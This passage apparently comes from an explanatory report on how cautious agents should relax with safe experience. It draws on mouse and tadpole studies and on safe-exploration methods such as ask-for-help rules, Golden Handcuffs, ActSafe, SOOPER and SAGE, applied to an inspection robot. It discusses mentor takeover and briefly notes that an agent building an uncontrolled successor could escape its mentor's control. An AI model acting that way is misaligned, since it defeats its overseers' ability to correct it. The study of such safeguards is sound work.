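Suppose a fast pass by a valve saves the inspection robot 2 minutes, but has a 1% chance of causing damage that takes 100 minutes to repair. The average gain is 0.98 minutes, so a robot that maximises the average drives fast. A robot with an α of 0.1 averages only the worst tenth of outcomes. Damage makes up a tenth of those, so their average is a loss of 8.2 minutes, and the robot stays slow.

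Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied CVaR to agents that are still learning how their world works. They proved that this protects against both bad luck and the possibility that the world is worse than the agent thinks. They tested it in a betting game in which the agent started with 10 units and could bet six times. The agent's prior put its average chance of winning each bet at about 91%. An agent that maximised its average result finished with 59.36 units on average but lost everything in the worst 3% of games. With α set at 0.2, the agent averaged 46.84 units and still lost everything in the worst 3% of games. With α set at 0.03, it finished with almost exactly the 10 units it had started with. A designer who makes α very low may therefore get a robot that hardly acts, even when it expects to do well.

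Shen and Dayan used nested CVaR, which applies the same pessimism at each step instead of once to the total. They fitted lower values of α to the timid mice than to the brave ones.

### When short visits prove too little

A timid mouse in the model has a firm prior that keeps it from staying long enough to correct its belief. Its short visits barely change the prior, and as its exploration pool runs down, it visits less often and gathers evidence even more slowly. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

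They predict that even the most timid mice would eventually approach confidently, because they are never attacked, but this might take a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this. Confident approaches also need not be longer. In the simplified version, suppose the inflexible mouse also has a higher prior mean for θ₃, 0.35 instead of 0.2. Short visits never test θ₃, so they cannot bring the hazard for three turns below 0.35. With a limit of 0.3, the mouse would still make only short visits after a thousand safe ones.

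The mouse may be updating its beliefs correctly on everything it observes, but what it observes depends on what it already believes.

### A familiar object in a new place

Akiti and colleagues gave nine other mice the object in their home cages for half an hour a day over several days before placing it in the arena. These mice still kept their tails behind them when they first approached, but they soon exposed their tails, and they spent more time near the object than mice that had never seen it. The researchers concluded that an object's unexpected appearance is enough to cause risk assessment, while its novelty suppresses the engagement that follows.

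Shen and Dayan classed eight of the nine mice that already knew the object as brave and one as intermediate. They compared the group with 11 brave mice from the main experiment. This probably understated the effect of familiarity, because it left out the mice most afraid of the new object. Even so, the mice that knew the object had lower and more certain estimates of the hazard, and smaller exploration pools. Their earlier experience seems to have reduced both their fear and their curiosity.

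The fitted hazard was close to zero from the start for three of the nine mice. The other six were somewhat cautious at first, perhaps because the place was new to them or because they had partly forgotten what they learned in the cage.

Eight of the nine mice were brave and none was timid, which may also be partly because they met the object in a small cage. A mouse in a small cage cannot keep far away from an object, so it has less opportunity to avoid learning whether the object is safe. The experiment did not test the effect of the cage separately from that of familiarity, but this explanation fits the model's prediction that forced exposure would speed up the change to confident approach.

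### Pessimism or risk aversion

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether the timid mice expected more danger or minded it more. A model in which every mouse had an α of 1 and only the priors varied fitted the behaviour equally well. But when all the mice shared one prior and only α varied, the model could not reproduce the full range of visits.

The robot's fast pass shows why the two are hard to separate. A robot that estimates a 1% chance of damage and has an α of 0.1 behaves exactly like one that estimates a 10% chance and maximises the average. Both stay slow because they calculate that the fast pass would lose 8.2 minutes.

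The two robots would behave differently after enough experience of a small, real danger. Suppose damage occurs on 0.5% of fast passes and both robots have learned this. The robot that maximises the average now expects a fast pass to gain it about 1.5 minutes, so it speeds up. The other still acts as though the chance were 5%, expects to lose 3.1 minutes, and stays slow. In the public reviews of *Risking your Tail*, the preprint of Shen and Dayan's paper, one reviewer noted that experience weakens the influence of a prior but does not remove risk aversion.

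The same problem may explain the odd result that mice that already knew the object had higher fitted values of α than the brave mice. It is more likely that the fit attributed some of the change in their beliefs to α than that a few sessions with a toy changed their temperament, though Shen and Dayan could not check this.

Designers can set the prior and α separately in their own robots. An inspector who has only a log of another company's robot can, like Shen and Dayan, only infer both from behaviour, so the inspector should ask for the settings. They matter because more safe visits will reduce caution caused by a pessimistic prior much sooner than caution caused by a very low α.

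Another reviewer said the whole model was still only a hypothesis about what goes on inside the mice, since the behaviour is simple enough to have several explanations. The model is also known to fit some of the data poorly. For example, the visits it predicts can only get longer, while those of a few mice became shorter.

### Bravery without a predator

Nothing in the arena could hurt the mice, so the fastest way to relax would always look best there. The experiment therefore does not show that the brave mice had the better policy.

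In the simplified version, if a predator really did detect a quarter of all two-turn visits, a mouse with the flexible prior would still have a 32% chance of making its first 4 visits undetected and going on to longer, more dangerous ones. A mouse with the inflexible prior needs 100 undetected visits first and would have practically no chance of getting them, so the inflexibility that seemed a fault in the harmless arena would protect it.

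Shen and Dayan add that a clever predator could wait until its prey had relaxed. Facing such a predator, both mice would be wrong to treat the early visits as evidence of safety.

### Why false alarms last

Self-censoring is an example of what Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what has gone well and avoids what has gone badly will find out when it has overrated an option, because it tries that option again. When it has underrated an option, it stays away and the mistake persists. This biases the learner against options that are new or have variable results, even if it has no dislike of risk.

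Suppose the robot inspects 100 harmless valves on every round, steam from a neighbouring pipe causes a false alarm on 1% of visits, and the robot permanently abandons any valve that gives an alarm. After 100 rounds it will have abandoned about 63 of them, and although each decision was understandable, no later evidence could reverse it.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the effect occurs even when a bad first impression only reduces later sampling, without ending it. In its example, payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17, because ten new samples dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Over many learners, the mean final average is −0.141,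 and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

Correct Bayesian updating removes the bias on average, but most learners still end with estimates that are too low, offset by a minority whose estimates are well above the true value. In a fleet of robots that visit equipment less often when it looks worse, most could be somewhat too cautious even if they all updated correctly. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it matters most for equipment that the robots seldom visit.

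Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all reduce the bias. But the learner then persists longer with options that really are bad. For the robot, that would mean driving into more leaks before it slowed down. It is better to let the robot learn quickly from a leak and to schedule return visits that can reveal false alarms.

### Choosing the steps, the prior and a floor

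A schedule of short visits followed by longer ones works only if each step provides evidence about the next. This is true in the mouse model, where a long stay carries all the dangers of a short one plus another. A robot that stops 2 metres from a valve, then 1 metre, then 50 centimetres, also gets useful evidence from each stop if the danger is escaping heat, which it would begin to detect from farther away. Smaller steps do not help if the valve vents only when touched.

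Where the danger does grow gradually, small steps limit the new risk the robot takes at once, but the approach takes longer. If the robot needs ten safe visits at each distance before it moves closer, an approach with three distances takes 30 visits before contact, and one with nine takes 90. The steps should be smallest where moving closer could do the most damage.

The designer also has to decide how firm the robot's first guess, or prior, should be. A flexible prior is suitable when a mistake would only dirty the camera. If a mistake could injure someone, the prior should be firm, and the designer should plan to change it with other evidence, such as trials on a valve in a test cell.

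A robot with a firm prior needs to keep making informative visits at some minimum rate, however cautious it has become. The mouse's regrowing pool also brings it back, but perhaps only for more of the short visits that taught it too little. The robot's required visits should go one step beyond what its current estimate allows.

In the simplified version, the mouse with a prior mean of 0.35 for θ₃ could never progress to three-turn visits by making only short ones. If something made it stay for three turns on one visit in ten, and nothing happened, its estimate of the hazard for three turns would fall below the limit after 41 of these longer stays. That would take 410 visits in all, or about four and a half months at three visits a day. If the pessimistic prior were correct, a predator would detect the mouse on about half of the forced visits, and the first few would probably reveal the danger.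 The robot should therefore make its forced visits when nobody is nearby, with parts that the plant can spare.

### Recognising a schedule that is stuck

The time a robot spends near a valve doesn't reliably show whether its schedule is stuck. Brave mice also spent less time at the object eventually, because they had explored it and lost interest. When they did go back, they still approached with their tails exposed, while timid mice were as guarded as they had been at the start. An engineer should therefore check the robot's speed and stopping distance on each visit as well as the number of visits.

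The log should also record when the robot last gathered evidence at each step. If a robot has made 500 safe visits at 2 metres and none at 1 metre, its estimate for 1 metre may still come almost entirely from the designer's first guess.

The designer can test the schedule by feeding a copy of the robot's program a simulated run of safe visits like those it now makes, perhaps a year's worth, and seeing whether it ever moves to the next step. If it doesn't, waiting will not help, and someone has to arrange a closer visit or change the prior. The same test can show that a schedule relaxes caution too easily. If four safe visits are enough to bring the robot within reach of a valve that could burn someone, the designer should make the prior firmer before the robot starts work.

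## Schedules for artificial agents: asking for help less often and widening the safe region

Mice hesitate around new things without being trained to, but standard learning agents do not. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Both had to cross an arena to a goal while a robot hunted them, and any mouse it caught received a blast of air. The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the standard agent in about 80%. But the mice paused near the entrance in 27.7% of runs and took 14.04 steps on average, while the agent never paused in 1,000 runs and took 7.09 steps. A single blast made a mouse avoid the robot from then on, whereas the agents typically needed several.

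Part of the difference may come from the rewards. The simulation gave 1 point for reaching the goal and took away 1 for a capture, but a mouse may dislike an air blast more than this penalty implies. The researchers then multiplied the penalty for captures by 200 and penalised situations in which the agent's possible actions had very different predicted values. With these changes, the agent paused in 32.4% of runs. A designer therefore has to build in the initial caution as well as the rule that lowers it.

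### Asking when nothing similar has come up

An agent can keep a list of the situations in which it has asked a mentor (a person or trusted policy) for help, and ask again whenever its current situation is too far from all of them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is safe. In their algorithm, an ordinary learning program proposes an action at each step, and the agent finds the nearest situation on its list in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is within a set distance, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds the current situation to the list. It also asks at random occasionally to improve the program's proposals.

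Suppose the inspection robot describes each visit only by the temperature of the pipe. The limit is 5°C, and the operator has told the robot that it may touch a valve at 40°C. If the program proposes touching a valve at 43°C, the robot touches it. At 47°C it has to ask, even if it has just touched the valve at 43°C without harm, because its own safe visits do not go on the list. This rule differs from habituation and prevents gradual drift. A robot that counted its own successes could go from 40°C to 43°C, then to 47°C, and eventually touch a valve at 100°C without asking again.

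The rule depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the action the mentor would choose there. Then, for any two situations s and s′:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ c × (distance between s and s′)

Using advice from a similar situation adds only a little risk, limited by the constant c. If c is 0.0001 per degree, using the advice for 40°C at 43°C adds at most 0.0003 to the chance of catastrophe.

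Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization is not enough by itself. If the agent asks for help at a shrinking share of steps, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides situations into sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions spread evenly across 10,000 sections but has asked about only 1,000 of them. In the other 9,000 it can only guess, and if it is wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

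The agent can do much better if the mentor's answers follow a pattern it can learn. It must know a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be limited enough for a standard algorithm to learn from. Then, as the planned run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps at which it asks for help. To achieve this, the designer sets a smaller distance limit for a longer run. A robot with a long working life may therefore ask more questions in total than one with a short life, but fewer per visit.

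### When mistakes are permanent

A robot could avoid every catastrophe by standing still, but it also has to finish its inspections. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that have to earn rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. Without outside help or prior knowledge, no agent can be sure of doing well in such a world. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, the agent can't tell which is which.

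Regret is how much less total reward the agent earns than a comparison policy, here the mentor's. In the 2025 study, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each follows its own path, so an agent that wrecks itself on the first day keeps accumulating regret every day afterwards. Under the criteria used in some earlier research, an agent only had to do as well as possible from whatever state it had reached, so a wrecked robot could count as a success.

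Plaut and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like those of the earlier study, both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero. The proof uses the earlier result on catastrophe. Suppose the agent's total extra risk of leaving the mentor's course is r. Even if the agent loses all later reward by leaving it, the regret over T steps is at most about r × T. With a risk of 0.001 and a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 steps' worth of reward.

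However, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the proven upper limit on that share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps in the run. Halving the limit takes a run 16 times as long when n is 1, and about 4 million times as long when n is 10. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the questions considerably, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

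The rule fails when two situations look close but differ in danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. They probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size alone would hide the jump. The robot has the same problem if it records temperature but not pressure. Similarity is also hard to measure. Finally, the algorithm cannot learn from close calls, so if a valve hisses when the robot touches it, the robot becomes no more careful.

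*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes ARIA, a system that learns from experience when an agent built on a language model should consult a stronger model. ARIA learned to consult in only 4 to 9 of 24 possible states. On a benchmark of dialogue and tool use, the only states it never encountered in training were those with explicit evidence of an error, partly because the agent seldom failed in an obvious way. A learned schedule like this has the least experience of the states where help might matter most, whereas a distance rule would treat those states as unfamiliar and ask for help.

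### Having more to lose after success

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proposed an agent that becomes more averse to novelty as its record improves, whereas a long safe record usually makes an agent bolder. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designer makes it believe that a reward could be as low as −L. It chooses actions by their expected value, an average of future rewards that gives later ones less weight.

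Suppose L is 999 and the agent has been earning 0.9 at every step. A new action will bring a reward of −999 at every step from then on with probability p, and a reward of 1 at every step otherwise. Its value is then 1 − 1,000p, so the agent prefers it only if p is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that had been earning 0.2 would accept a p of up to 8 in 10,000. The more successful agent accepts less risk because it has less to gain from trying something new and more to lose.

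Success does relax this agent in familiar circumstances, because it becomes more confident that the rewards there will continue. A robot that had passed the old valves for years would drive past them freely but be especially reluctant to try anything on the new type. In habituation, by contrast, years of harmless exposure to the old valves might weaken an animal's response to a new type or leave it unchanged, but would not normally strengthen it.

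The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the best value it expects is −1 or lower. If the alternative to disaster is a reward of 1 for ever, this takes a 1 in 500 chance of permanent disaster. The agent also follows a mentor at random, because otherwise it might never discover good strategies that it is too wary to try by itself. At step t, if the agent is in control, it starts a random period under a mentor with this probability:

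t^(−1/3)

The period lasts for this number of steps:

ln t / (6(1 − γ))

γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead. For this value, the table shows the share of time a mentor is in control because of the random periods alone.

| Steps so far | Chance of starting a period | Length of the period | Agent's own steps between periods | Mentor's share |
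|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 99 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 999 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 9,999 | 4.4% |

A robot that makes one decision per second without stopping takes under 12 days to reach a million steps and about 32 years to reach a billion. The mentor's share would fall below half after nearly nine months. A plant could hardly provide a person for that long, but the mentor can also be a trusted program. An agent that plans less far ahead needs less mentoring. With γ at 0.9, the mentor's share at a million steps is about 19%.

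### Why a good record cannot rule out disaster

The agent's prior includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any event that has not happened yet, such as the robot's arm touching a valve of the new type, one possible program produces ordinary rewards until that event and −L forever afterwards. This program fits the record perfectly, however long and successful it is. If the event is simple to describe, the program is short and keeps enough weight to lower the agent's expected value as soon as the event occurs.

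Ebtekar and Cohen turned this into a guarantee. If L is large enough, the agent will never cause a given event by its own choice until a mentor has caused it. How large L must be depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event:

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

The constant C does not depend on the event. Each extra bit in the description doubles the required L, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe requires an L about a million times larger. The protection is therefore strongest for disasters that are simple to describe.

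The guarantee also implies a schedule for relaxing once mentors have set a precedent. Suppose L is 1,000 times the minimum for touching the new valve. By the formula in the proof, the agent cannot choose to touch one until at least 36 touches have occurred under a mentor's control, and it may still decline after the 36th. Mentors provide the evidence that makes the touch less novel, so the agent does not take the early risks itself.

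This caution makes the agent hand over more often. The expected number of handovers for safety has an upper limit that does not grow with time but is roughly proportional to L. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 69 million steps, though the actual number may be far lower.

Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers every possible program, and experiments have yet to show how well an approximation would balance safety against performance. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never reach an achievement that is simple to describe and beyond every mentor. The mentors must be safe even in situations that another policy has created, which is a stronger requirement than being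 safe when they work alone. If the agent built a successor without Golden Handcuffs, a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Widening the safe region from its edge

An agent can widen its range of behaviour without a mentor if it can measure harm and if small changes in its behaviour cause only small changes in harm. It starts with behaviour it knows to be safe, measures the results, and adds similar behaviour once the measurements leave a large enough safety margin. Sui and colleagues (2015) used this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt. Later versions have worked on real machines, but *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) explains that keeping an explicit record of the safe region limits these methods to controllers with few adjustable settings.

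ActSafe uses a world model, a learned predictor of what the agent will observe next, that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each policy, the agent considers every version of the world that is still plausible and takes the one in which the policy does the most harm. It adds a new policy to the safe region if some policy already in the region satisfies this condition:

(worst-case harm of the old policy) + (largest possible difference in harm between the two) ≤ d

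The limit d is the most harm the designer will accept on average in one episode, such as a single inspection round.

Suppose the limit on harm per round, d, is 0.10, and stopping 10 cm closer to a valve can add at most 0.02 to that harm. At 1 metre, the robot's worst-case estimate of the harm is 0.08, which is below the limit but lets it move only 10 cm closer. More visits reduce the estimate for 1 metre to 0.04, so the robot may stop as close as 70 cm. If visits at 70 cm then reduce the estimate there to 0.06, it may go to 50 cm. The robot stops advancing when the real harm leaves too little margin for another step.

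During the expansion stage, the agent chooses the policy with the most uncertain outcomes within the safe region, because that policy provides the most information about what lies beyond that region. The timid mice, by contrast, kept making short visits that taught them little. In ActSafe, the expansion stage lasts for a set number of episodes, after which the agent pursues its ordinary task.

According to As and colleagues, the agent stays within the harm limit in every episode with high probability, and after a finite number of episodes it comes close to the best policy it could safely reach. But the number of episodes in the proof can be enormous, and it rises at least 64-fold if each episode has twice as many steps.

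"Safe" in this guarantee means that the average harm stays below d. If d allows one collision per 100 rounds, a robot that makes one round a day could stay within the limit and still have three or four collisions a year. That rate may be acceptable for scratches but not for burns. The designer would have to give burns much more weight in the measure of harm or set a separate limit for them.

In the simplest simulated tests, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole, ActSafe caused no harm during learning. A version that ignored its own uncertainty earned higher rewards but did cause harm. In harder tasks with camera images, ActSafe greatly reduced violations of the limit compared with other methods but did not always eliminate them. It also needed 200,000 initial steps during which safety did not count. A plant would have to provide that practice in a simulator or behind a barrier.

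### Keeping a slow policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called SOOPER, which starts with a slow but safe policy. Before each action, the agent adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy acts.

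Suppose the robot's limit for a round is 10 units of harm and it has already used 4. Its pessimistic estimate of the remaining harm if it passes a valve fast is 7. The total would be 11, so it passes slowly. After more experience the estimate falls to 5, which brings the total to 9, and the robot may pass fast. It is less cautious because it is less uncertain. If passing fast turned out to be dangerous, the estimate would stay high however often the robot considered it.

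The agent practises in its own world model, and each episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only the modest reward it could expect from the safe policy, so it learns to find better routes that do not trigger the fallback. Wendl and colleagues proved that the agent stays within the limit on average harm throughout learning, with high probability, and that its regret per episode, compared with the best safe policy, approaches zero. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to pass three tyres to reach a goal. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

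Both methods depend on a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. If the model is overconfident, the actual harm can exceed the worst case it predicts. The starting policies must also be safe, and harm must change smoothly with behaviour. A valve that vents only on contact breaks this last condition unless the designer has allowed for a very steep change in harm, and that allowance might keep the robot from ever getting close enough to do its work.

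The guarantees also apply only to separate episodes with a reset in between. A race car can return to the start line after each attempt, but if a robot cracks a valve, the valve is still cracked in every later round. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. The ask-for-help rule has a guarantee better suited to irreversible damage, provided that a mentor is available.

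### Relaxing as predictions improve

An agent can also judge familiarity by how well it predicts what happens next. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, used this idea in a driving agent called SAGE. The agent hands control to an expert, which may be a person or another program, when a quantity they call fear exceeds a threshold. Fear combines the predicted probability of a safety violation, ĉ, with the uncertainty of the world model, σ̂:

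F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

The designer chooses β, the weight of predicted harm relative to uncertainty. The threshold, τ, depends on how wrong the latest prediction was:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min)

C is the difference between the predicted and observed state, and ρ rescales it. If ρ runs from 0 to 1, perfect predictions raise the threshold to τ_max and very poor ones lower it to τ_min.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the threshold can vary between 0.3 and 0.7. On an unfamiliar road, the agent predicts a 20% chance of a violation, its uncertainty is 0.6 and ρ is 1. Fear is then 0.40 and the threshold 0.30, so the expert takes over. After practice, the predicted chance is still 20%, but uncertainty has fallen to 0.1 and ρ to 0.1. Fear is now 0.15 and the threshold 0.66, so the agent keeps control. Experience has both lowered the agent's fear and raised its threshold, without changing the danger it predicts.

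SAGE also learns from the expert's actions. In one simulation, the agent drove one route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another for 500. Its fear signal and the number of takeovers rose immediately after the switch and declined as it adapted. In another, Hu and colleagues took recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's data and made the other vehicles behave more dangerously. SAGE collided in 13.2% of the dangerous versions of 100 scenes held out of training, compared with 43.8% for a standard learning agent and 29.0% for an earlier method that also learned a fear signal. SAGE's average speed was only about 5% lower than the standard agent's.

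On a real wheeled robot, SAGE reached the goal in all 80 indoor runs, compared with 47 for the standard agent and 70 for the next best method. The runs covered four layouts with 20 trials each, so by the zero-failure formula the failure rate in any one layout could still be as high as 14%. These comparisons test the whole system, including the lessons from the expert, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the moving threshold.

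### Predictable is not the same as harmless

The main objection to SAGE's threshold is that a predictable situation can still be dangerous. With the numbers above, an agent that is certain a violation is coming, and has no uncertainty about anything else, has a fear of 0.5. The expert would take over on an unfamiliar road, but on a familiar one the threshold is 0.66, so the agent keeps control. SAGE's training also discourages actions that raise its fear, which may keep the agent out of such situations, but the takeover rule itself would fail. A designer can fix this by making β larger than τ_max, so that the fear from a certain violation always exceeds the threshold.

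That repair works only if the world model predicts the harm. Suppose a valve leaks on 1 touch in 500, and the robot has touched it 200 times without a leak. Its world model has no examples of leaks and predicts every ordinary touch almost perfectly. The predicted harm, the uncertainty and the prediction error may all be close to zero, so the rule reduces the robot's caution to the minimum. Yet 200 safe touches cannot even rule out a leak on 1 touch in 100, according to the zero-failure formula.

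Fear also doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be, because ĉ is only the probability of a violation. A 1% chance of scraping the paint and a 1% chance of scalding a worker produce the same fear. The designer could replace ĉ with the average loss, so that severe accidents count for more.

A faulty sensor could be even more misleading. If the robot's camera freezes, every new image is the same as the last and so is easy to predict. The prediction error falls, and the threshold rises just when the robot can no longer see. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that damaged or degraded sensors may make the fear signal unreliable. The agent also can't calculate the error until it has seen what happened, so a sudden burst of vapour would lower the threshold only for the next step, after the burst had hit the robot.

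Prediction error is therefore a better reason to restore caution than to relax it. The robot should slow down or call the operator after a large error, because something about the situation is new or has changed. A small error shows only that the situation resembles what the robot has seen before. The designer could let large errors lower the threshold, but let it rise again only as far as the record of safe exposures or other evidence about the valve justifies.

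### Choosing a schedule

A robot can use different schedules for different decisions. For example, it could ask the operator before touching an unfamiliar valve, and use a widening safe region to decide how close to stop when it is only taking photographs. The table lists the conditions that favour each schedule.

| Conditions | Suitable schedule | What the designer must establish first |
|---|---|---|
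| Mistakes are permanent, a mentor can answer at any time, and a few measurements describe the danger | Ask when nothing similar has come up | The measurements include everything that changes the danger |
| Trusted mentors can take control for long periods, and the work needs no strategies beyond theirs | An approximation of Golden Handcuffs | The approximation keeps the protection, and the mentors never cause the harm |
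| Harm is measurable and increases gradually, and a small average amount is acceptable | Widen the safe region, as in ActSafe | The starting policies are safe, and the model's uncertainty is honest |
| A slow, safe routine already exists, and people can reset the robot between attempts | Fall back on the safe routine, as in SOOPER | The routine is safe in every plausible version of the world |
| Surroundings change often, an expert can take over at once, and the training data include examples of the harm | Adjust the threshold for takeover, as in SAGE | A confident prediction of serious harm always triggers a takeover |
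| Harm is sudden and severe, no data include it, and nobody can advise the robot | None of these | The robot stays cautious until tests elsewhere provide evidence |

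## Deciding how far relaxed caution should extend

Once the inspection robot has relaxed about the new type of valve in the storage hall, it will eventually meet one in the boiler house, or a slightly larger model from the same maker. It has no safe exposures to either. If it treats every small difference as new, it will keep approaching slowly for years, but if it ignores differences, it will drive fast past valves it knows nothing about. Animals also have to decide which differences matter, and wood frog tadpoles do this in a surprising way.

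### Tadpoles that trusted an unfamiliar newt

Wood frogs that smell salamanders before hatching, without coming to harm, later fail to learn that salamanders are dangerous. Ferrari and Chivers (2011), in *Learning about non-predators and safe places*, examined how far this learned safety spreads. They again exposed embryos to tiger salamander odour with no sign of danger. Later they tried to teach the tadpoles that one of three animals was a predator: the salamander, a closely related red-bellied newt, or a goldfish. They then tested how the tadpoles responded to the odours.

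The tadpoles learned to fear the goldfish normally, but they did not learn to fear the salamander or the newt, although they had no earlier experience of newts. Learned safety had spread completely from the salamander to its relative, the newt. Prey that have learned to fear one predator also respond to its unfamiliar relatives, but less strongly, so learned danger spreads only in part.

The experiment tested only one close relative, a newt, and one distant species, a goldfish, so it doesn't show where between them the relaxed caution stops. More lessons might also have overcome the effect of the earlier safe exposure, as they did in damselfish.

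### Whether the asymmetry is adaptive

It seems backwards that learned safety spreads further than learned danger, because hiding from a harmless newt wastes some feeding time, while ignoring a dangerous one can be fatal.

Latent inhibition protects prey from learning to fear harmless species. One argument for extending it to the close relatives of a species known to be harmless is that this species' harmlessness is some evidence that its relatives are harmless too.

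*Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason to attend to safety. In its model, an animal decides how much to forage as the risk of predation changes. It divides its attention between danger cues, most precise when risk is high, and safety cues, most precise when risk is low. The smell of a predator might be a danger cue, and the sight of other prey feeding in the open a safety cue. Animals in the model did better when they paid more attention to safety cues. Knowing the exact risk changed little when risk was high, because they hardly foraged then anyway, but when risk was low it affected how much they ate.

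The model explains why information about safety is valuable, but its cues concern current risk. A harmless salamander smelled weeks ago is much weaker evidence about a newt today. It might justify starting out relaxed about newts, but it is harder to see how it could justify ignoring a direct lesson that newts are dangerous, as the tadpoles did. The asymmetry may still benefit tadpoles in ponds where most salamanders and newts are harmless to them, but this experiment can't establish that.

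### What a robot should inherit

A designer can separate the danger estimate from the speed of learning. A robot could start with a somewhat lower danger estimate for a new type of valve after safe experience with a similar type, while still learning about leaks at full speed.

The earlier example gives a way to work out how much it should inherit. There, each new type of valve had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and relaxing paid once that chance fell below 1 in 90. Let q be the current chance that a well-tested type is dangerous. Let s be the chance that a second type shares its status because the two have the same design. Otherwise the second type's status is unrelated, and its chance of being dangerous is still 10%. The chance that the second type is dangerous is then:

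s × q + (1 − s) × 0.1

Even if the first type is certainly harmless, the robot should relax about the second only if s is above 89%. If the robot has just enough evidence to relax about the first type, q is 1 in 90 and the result is above 1 in 90 for any s below 1, so the robot should stay cautious about the second type.

But if the first type is dangerous, the second has at least a 10% chance of being dangerous whatever s is, so the robot should be careful with it. With these losses, the robot should generalize danger more widely than safety, which is the opposite of what the tadpoles did.

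The safe record still gives the robot a head start with a new type. If s is 80% and the first type is harmless, the second starts at 2% instead of 10%, and the robot needs about 600 safe cautious approaches to it instead of about 2,290. Mice that already knew the toy from their home cages had a similar head start in the arena.

The calculation depends on s, which the designer cannot estimate from safe visits to the first type. The value has to come from engineering knowledge, such as knowing that the two types share a seal or vent. Without such knowledge, the designer should set s to zero.

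### Safety learned in one place

Latent inhibition also weakens when the place changes, as Hall and Honey demonstrated in 1989. Wagner attributed this to priming by the familiar place. In *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), Gershman, Blei and Niv propose instead that the animal sorts its experiences into groups, each with its own hidden, or latent, cause. On their account, a change of place makes the animal more likely to start a new group.

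The sorting begins with a rule that favours large groups. After t events, the chance that the next one belongs to an old cause k, before the animal looks at the event itself, is:

N_k / (t + α)

N_k is the number of events already in that group. The chance of a new cause is:

α / (t + α)

A higher α makes the animal more likely to assume new causes. The simulations mostly use α = 0.1. The animal then multiplies each chance by how well the event fits the group. For a feature with two possible values, the fit is the share of the group's events with the same value, after adding one imaginary event with each value. A new group has only the imaginary events, so its fit is always one half.

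### A worked example of sorting

Suppose the robot sorts its visits by outcome (leak or no leak), room (storage hall or boiler house) and pipe temperature (cold or hot). It has made ten safe visits to cold pipes in the storage hall and put them all in one group. On its next visit, to a hot pipe in the boiler house, the valve leaks.

Before looking at the details, the robot favours the old group by 10 to 0.1, or 100 to 1. But none of its ten visits involved a leak, the boiler house or a hot pipe. For each of these features, the old group's fit is 1/12 and a new group's is 1/2, which divides the odds by 6. The three features together reduce the odds to 100/216, so the chance of a new cause is 68%.

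The table shows this case and three others, for a robot with ten safe visits and one with a hundred.

| Next visit | Chance of a new cause after 10 safe visits | Chance of a new cause after 100 safe visits |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, storage hall, cold pipe | 2% | 1% |
| No leak, boiler house, hot pipe | 16% | 57% |
| Leak, boiler house, cold pipe | 16% | 57% |
| Leak, boiler house, hot pipe | 68% | 99% |

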